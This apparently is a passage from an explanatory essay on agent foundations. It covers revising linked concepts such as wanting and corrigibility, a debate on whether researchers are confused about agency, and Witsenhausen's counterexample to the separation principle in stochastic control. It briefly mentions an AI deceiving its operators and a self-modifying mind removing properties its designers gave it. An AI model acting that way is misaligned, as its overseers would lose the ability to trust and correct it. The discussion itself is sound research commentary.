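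Dai concludes that if the choice of representation shouldn't matter, this counts against Yudkowsky's proposal. That follows only if we have no evidence about where the line falls. For people we often have some, such as which forecast the walker heard and what she told her friend about it. But the example does give a good reason to take a contingent line seriously, namely that somebody intends to change only what is on one side of it.

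### Revising linked concepts together

The philosopher Paul Churchland goes further and expects neuroscience to discard beliefs and desires altogether, as chemistry discarded phlogiston. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment, warns that discarding a concept can be harder than it looks. Some confused concepts serve a purpose that any successful theory must also serve, so a theorist who bans the word tends to rebuild the concept from other concepts, usually badly and without noticing. Benson-Tilsen compares this to Greenspun's tenth rule, a programmers' joke that every sufficiently complicated C or Fortran program contains a slow, buggy version of half of the language Lisp.

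Wanting is the main example of a concept that is hard to replace, even though nobody has a clear account of what it is for a mind to want something and a utility function captures only part of it. A very useful AI would probably choose actions for their consequences. If we described it without the concept of wanting, we would still have to ask what determines which consequences it aims for, which is again a question about what it wants. Supporters of active inference had a similar problem when they replaced desires with optimistic predictions and then needed a separate matrix to protect those predictions from the evidence. By contrast, Benson-Tilsen thinks AI designers can safely drop the idea of anger, because no promising plan depended on it.

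Repairing a concept is also difficult, because concepts depend on each other. Take the claim that a *corrigible* AI, one that accepts correction, doesn't optimise to deceive its operators. To work out what "corrigible" should mean, we have to ask what counts as optimising and deceiving. Those questions raise others, until there are too many to handle.

Benson-Tilsen's 2023 remedy is a *hermeneutic net*, an attempt to analyse all the linked concepts at once. For each concept, the theorist collects clear examples and near misses, formal definitions and what they leave out, claims that the concept has to make true, and places where these demands conflict. The theorist also asks whether the concept is needed at all. This first pass can leave a concept unfinished. Work on "action", for instance, can stop once it is far enough along to help with "decision". After changing a concept, the theorist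 restates the examples and claims that use it and checks what they now require of the linked concepts.

The case for working on many concepts together is that an improvement may need several changes at once, even though each change would make things worse on its own. The distinctions in decision theory do seem to be linked. Jeffrey's single set of propositions removed Savage's impossible acts but also lost the unique probability function. When Jiang moved the boundary of a game-playing program, its states and optimal policy both changed. But Benson-Tilsen presents this approach as an untested idea and just the obvious thing to try. It also depends on recognising bad ideas early, since otherwise all the new concepts will share the old mistakes.

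### Does agency need new concepts?

Such a large project makes sense only if the existing concepts are badly inadequate. People in agent foundations often say that "we are confused about agency". Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student advised by Marcus Hutter, argues in *We are confused about agency* (2026) that this is an overstatement, and is about 65% confident that it is simply wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already contain extensive work on agency, and they share powerful concepts such as probability. Wyeth compares agency to life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, and some limits, such as those of thermodynamics, but work through many different mechanisms. Researchers should therefore say which particular thing confuses them. Wyeth's examples include how to read what a powerful learning system knows, and what it means for one system to reliably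 let another correct it.

Richard Ngo replies in the comments that people can be confused about something and still have a theory of it, as physicists before Einstein had equations about space and time that made accurate predictions. He says agency has a theory, expected utility maximisation, but its anomalies suggest that a much better one can be found. Wyeth answers that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, and sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited resources. Another commenter argues that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal ones as the limits disappear, much as new theories in physics recover the old ones. Wyeth points out that this describes what such a theory would be like but doesn't show that one exists.

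Einstein's example supports both Wyeth and Ngo. Wyeth notes that Einstein seems to have started from a specific problem, that the speed of light is the same for observers moving at different speeds. Ngo also wants researchers to start from the clearest anomalies, so in practice their advice is similar. They differ over whether to expect a single new framework or several partial theories.

Benson-Tilsen replies that the comparison with life counts against Wyeth. Biologists before Darwin also had a large literature, and a biologist in 1900 had Darwin's theory but still lacked the idea of networks of genes that regulate each other. This is a good reply because it shows that a field can know a great deal and still lack basic concepts, but it doesn't show that this field lacks them. Benson-Tilsen's more direct evidence is having searched several fields for what alignment needs and found little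 of it. That is some evidence, but others can't easily check it.

Wyeth eventually agrees that researchers lack the concepts they need for aligning AI, but thinks it is a strategic mistake to study what a mind is in order to find out what trust is. Benson-Tilsen replies that a mind that can change itself might remove any property its designers gave it, so the designers need to know which parts of a mind will last. That is a strong reason to want a general theory of self-modifying minds, but less of a reason to postpone narrower questions about systems that can't rewrite themselves.

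### Testing a reframing on a control problem

A modeller can test one proposed change without settling that dispute. It helps to know whether a line could go elsewhere, whether a model can do without it and which results would change, but this doesn't yet decide whether to move it. Four further steps can:

1. Describe one small case both ways and check that the descriptions agree.
2. Find conditions under which the old line provably costs nothing.
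3. Drop those conditions one at a time and measure the loss.
4. Look for the old line inside the new description, in case it has returned under another name.

Engineers who control something they can't observe exactly usually separate estimation from control. Suppose a ship's distance from its course is zero on average with a standard deviation of 2 km, and a position reading has an error with a standard deviation of 1 km. The captain wants to minimise the square of the distance that remains plus the square of her correction. If she knew the distance, she should correct half of it. Since she doesn't, her best estimate is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of the reading, and she should correct half of that, or 0.4 of the reading. A better instrument would change only the 0.8 and more expensive fuel would change only the half, so two engineers could work on them separately. Under the proposed reframing, they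 would instead look directly for the best rule from readings to corrections, which here is also to correct 0.4 of the reading.

The *separation principle* extends this result to many steps. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) sets out the standard version, in which the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) and the costs are quadratic. The best controller then multiplies a running estimate of the state by a factor that engineers can calculate in advance. The proof requires that the error in the estimate not depend on the steering. In continuous time, this means ruling out the possibility that a nonlinear steering rule could extract extra information from the readings. Many early writers assumed the error was independent without proving it, and the assumption does sound obvious, since the captain knows her own corrections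 and can subtract them.

*Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) gives a more general version, in which the estimator passes on a probability distribution instead of one number. The main condition then concerns the *information pattern*, which specifies what information the controller has at each decision.

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen kept the linear system, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs but changed the information pattern. There are two controllers. The first sees the state exactly and can shift it, but pays k² times the square of the shift. The second can shift the state for free, but sees it only through noise with a standard deviation of 1 and doesn't know what the first one saw. The total cost is the first controller's payment plus the square of the final distance from zero. In the usual example, the initial state has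 a standard deviation of 5 and k is 0.2:

| Rules | Average cost |
|---|---|
| First controller does nothing | 0.962 |
| Best linear rules | 0.960 |
| Witsenhausen's rule | 0.404 |
| Best known rule in 2014 | 0.167 |

Under Witsenhausen's rule, the first controller moves every positive state to 5 and every negative state to −5. The penalty for moving a state of 3.2 is 0.04 × 1.8², or about 0.13. If the second controller then reads 4.3, the state is almost certainly 5, so it subtracts 5, which leaves zero. The first controller's move therefore also signals the new state to the second controller. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Optimization Approach for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Control Settings*, reached an average total penalty of 0.167 with a more elaborate rule that has several sloping steps.

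The loss from using linear rules can be much larger. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) show in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* that, with a standard deviation of 500 and a k of 0.01, the best linear rules have a cost of about 1, while moving the state to the nearest of a row of points about 9.9 apart has a cost of 0.0009. Grover and Sahai (2010) show in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* that the Gaussian noise is not responsible, because nonlinear rules can still outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor if the noise is bounded, or if an adversary chooses the disturbance within bounds. However, a fast and perfectly reliable link between the controllers makes linear rules optimal again.

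In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) proved exactly when linear rules are best. Linear rules are best for every k if the initial state's standard deviation is at most 0.5. If it is 1, they are best only when k is at least about 1.57, and if it is 5, only when k is at least about 1.98. When k is below the threshold, no formula built from polynomials and roots can describe the first controller's best rule.

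Linear rules can be best even when the two jobs are not separate. With a standard deviation of 1 and k = 2, the first controller should shrink the state by about 7%, which lowers the total cost from 0.5 to 0.483. The second controller can shift the state without penalty, so shrinking it first helps only by making the second controller's estimate more accurate.

The new description keeps part of the old distinction between estimation and control. The second controller's best rule is always to estimate the state from its reading and subtract the estimate, so estimation is still a separate task. But we have to drop the assumption that the first controller's action only controls, because actions can also carry messages. An anomaly led to this idea, and the old theorem remains true within its limits.

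An engineer should therefore keep the separation for a single controller that remembers its readings and actions, and reconsider it when one controller's actions affect what another sees. Giving it up can make the design problem much harder, because even simplified versions of Witsenhausen's problem are NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method for solving large cases. It may be easier to connect the controllers so that linear rules work again. But Grover and colleagues warn that the connection has to be nearly perfect, because nonlinear rules can still outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor when it is noisy.
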